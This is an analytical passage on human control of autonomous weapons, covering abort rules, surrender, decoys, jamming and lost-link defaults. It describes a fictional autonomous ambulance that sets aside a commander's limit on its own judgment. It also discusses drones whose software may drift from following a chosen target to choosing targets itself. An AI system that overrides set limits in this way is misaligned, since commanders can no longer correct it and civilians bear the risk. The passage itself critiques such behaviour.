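*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's term for a looser relationship between commander and machine. It starts from mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. A commander would give a machine the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk. The machine could then use "disciplined initiative", and even divide its task among other machines.

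Mission command works between people because they share training and trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust, though a commander can have confidence in it. They also accept that its actions may not always be predictable, and propose shaping its decisions with constraints and preferences instead of trying to foresee each one. This would make the machine more useful when plans fail. But a person can foresee less of what it will do, which weakens the main reason for thinking that judgment before launch is enough.

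### A bus, a surrender and a decoy

Suppose the munition has found a radar vehicle in the valley, as the commander intended, when a bus pulls up beside it. The area and time limits made this unlikely, but they cannot protect the passengers once the bus is there. An abort condition could, if the software recognises buses or breaks off the attack whenever another vehicle comes close. Under Devitt's method, a simulation might have led the planners to add that condition. Hepworth and colleagues would want the machine to infer from the commander's intent that it should wait. Amoroso and Tamburrini would generally rely on an operator to refuse, which requires a working link and enough time.

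If none of these works, investigators can still trace the decision to the commander. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on what was foreseeable. A commander could not reasonably expect a bus on an abandoned track but should have planned for one on a school route at four in the afternoon, though the harm to the passengers is the same in either case.

Surrender is harder to plan for. Suppose the radar's crew switches it off, climbs out and stands beside it with raised hands. The crew is still within the limits on area, time and type of target, and narrowing those limits would not protect them. A rule to abort when the radar stops transmitting would save this crew, but it would also let any crew escape by pressing a switch. Only a person, or software that reliably recognises surrender, can tell a crew that has surrendered from one that has merely switched off its radar. This is the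 best argument for keeping an operator involved when a weapon attacks crewed vehicles, even in an empty desert.

An enemy who learns that the munition attacks vehicles with a certain outline and signal can exploit those limits by building a cheap decoy. In the valley, the attacker would only lose a munition, but in the town an enemy could park the decoy outside a clinic and film the result. The decoy might also fool an operator watching a video feed, so human approval is a weaker safeguard here than against attacking people who surrender. Keeping the weapon away from places where a mistake would kill someone is more dependable, because it works whether or not anybody recognises the decoy.

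### Artillery and mines already do this

Wood's best reply to critics is that soldiers have never fully controlled what happens after they fire. A gunner cannot recall a shell in flight if a car drives up to the target. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from cannot be sure no civilian is inside. If control had to last until impact, he argues, long-range artillery, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines would all be objectionable.

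This shows that control until impact cannot be a requirement for every weapon. But the risk varies greatly between weapons. Suppose a gunner fires at a point on the road near the town, where 200 vehicles pass every hour, and the shell is in the air for a minute. About three vehicles will pass that point during the flight. In six hours, the loitering munition could encounter 1,200. The gunner chose where the shell would land, but the munition would select its own targets from those vehicles, ignoring most of them.

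The comparison with artillery therefore supports a weapon that searches a small area for a few minutes, and gives much less support to one that searches a large area for hours.

Mines are a closer match for a long search, since a mine can wait for years and nobody knows who will set it off. Governments have used treaties to limit that risk. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans its members from using anti-personnel mines. Under an amended protocol to the conventional weapons treaty, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that a force scatters from aircraft or guns must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of the total still works after 120 days.

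People set those limits before launch, using numerical thresholds that an engineer can test. The history of mines is a reason to write similar numbers for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify assuming that existing practice makes those weapons acceptable.

### When the radio link fails

A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that humans should exercise their judgment before a weapon is deployed, because American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. Other weapons start out under an operator's control and then lose the communications link.

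Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. It could finish an attack on a tank the operator had chosen, but could not look for another.

The 2023 version dropped this rule. But a drone designed to find new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and would normally need the senior review, so engineers cannot add that mode as a minor backup.

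Jamming in Ukraine is one reason they might want to. The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it by video. As the drone comes down, hills and buildings can block its signal, and it gets closer to the enemy's jammers. Radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator transmits from 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the operator's.

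Engineers on both sides found two main solutions. One was to connect the drone to its operator with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so a person can steer until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. The other was to let software finish the attack. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software follows its image and steers towards it without a link to the operator. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds.

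In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that automated guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures are estimates, not results from a controlled test. At the midpoint of each range, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it, which helps explain why the method spread.

Software designed to follow a target chosen by an operator can gradually start choosing targets itself. Suppose an operator marks a green truck for a drone to attack. The truck drives under some trees, and ten seconds later two green trucks come out. If the software picks one, it has made a new identification, although the operator would say that it only completed the attack. Designers can prevent this by making the drone break off the attack whenever it loses sight of the target for more than a second or two.

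By 2026 there was evidence that some drones went further by finding targets themselves. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U can do this. In the attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, people reportedly picked a small area and software picked the target inside it. The Bakhmut account comes from the drones' maker, which has an interest in making them sound capable.

The public evidence for drones that search wide areas for hours is weaker. Hepworth and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use. That claim was already doubtful, given the Harpy, and the two attacks in Ukraine make it harder to defend.

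### Abort, continue or search

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its operator disappears. Scharre's fail-safe and fail-deadly rules, described earlier, differ over whether it may attack anything new. For a weapon on its way to a target, there are three basic choices:

| Default | What the weapon does | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Breaks off, then returns, lands or destroys itself | Nothing is attacked unwatched | The enemy can stop attacks with a jammer |
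| Continue | Attacks the target the operator chose | Jamming in the last seconds does not save the target | It may hit a bus that arrived after the link failed |
| Search | Looks for another target within set limits | It can still hit targets that have moved | It chooses targets that nobody has seen |

Aborting is usually the safest choice for civilians, but it can still cause harm. A drone that returns with a live warhead can endanger its own side or show the enemy where its operator is, and one that crashes may hit a house. The commander should choose where it comes down. The engineer also has to decide how long the drone must go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. If the limit is half a second, a drone flying behind a row of trees might abandon its mission.

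If a drone loses its link, whether it continues the attack should depend on how recently a person saw the target. Suppose a civilian vehicle passes close to the target every ten minutes on average. The chance that one arrives within 20 seconds is about 3%, but within ten minutes it is about 63%. A drone that loses its link 20 seconds before impact is much like a missile already in flight. A slower drone that loses its link ten minutes before impact should normally abort, unless the target is somewhere civilians are very unlikely to be.

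In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, an uncrewed ground ambulance is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour without approval because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision once contact returns.

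That seems the right decision for an ambulance, because waiting might have killed the soldier and the detour endangered few other people. But an armed drone that relaxed its limits in the same way might attack a vehicle 200 metres outside the permitted area because destroying it served the mission, and approval afterwards would not undo the attack. If a machine may set aside a limit when it cannot reach its commander, the limit protects people least when nobody can correct the machine. Under Devitt's approach, the weapon could not depart from the authorised actions, which is safer for anything that carries explosives.

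If a drone starts searching for new targets whenever it loses contact, enemy jamming or a faulty antenna determines when people stop choosing the targets. A commander who launched it expecting to approve every attack may not have checked whether the area was suitable for attacks without human approval.

A force could avoid this by allowing a search only where the commander would have launched the same weapon without a link. The munition in the valley could then spend the rest of its 20 minutes searching. Near the town, it would have to break off, even if that meant losing both the munition and the radar.
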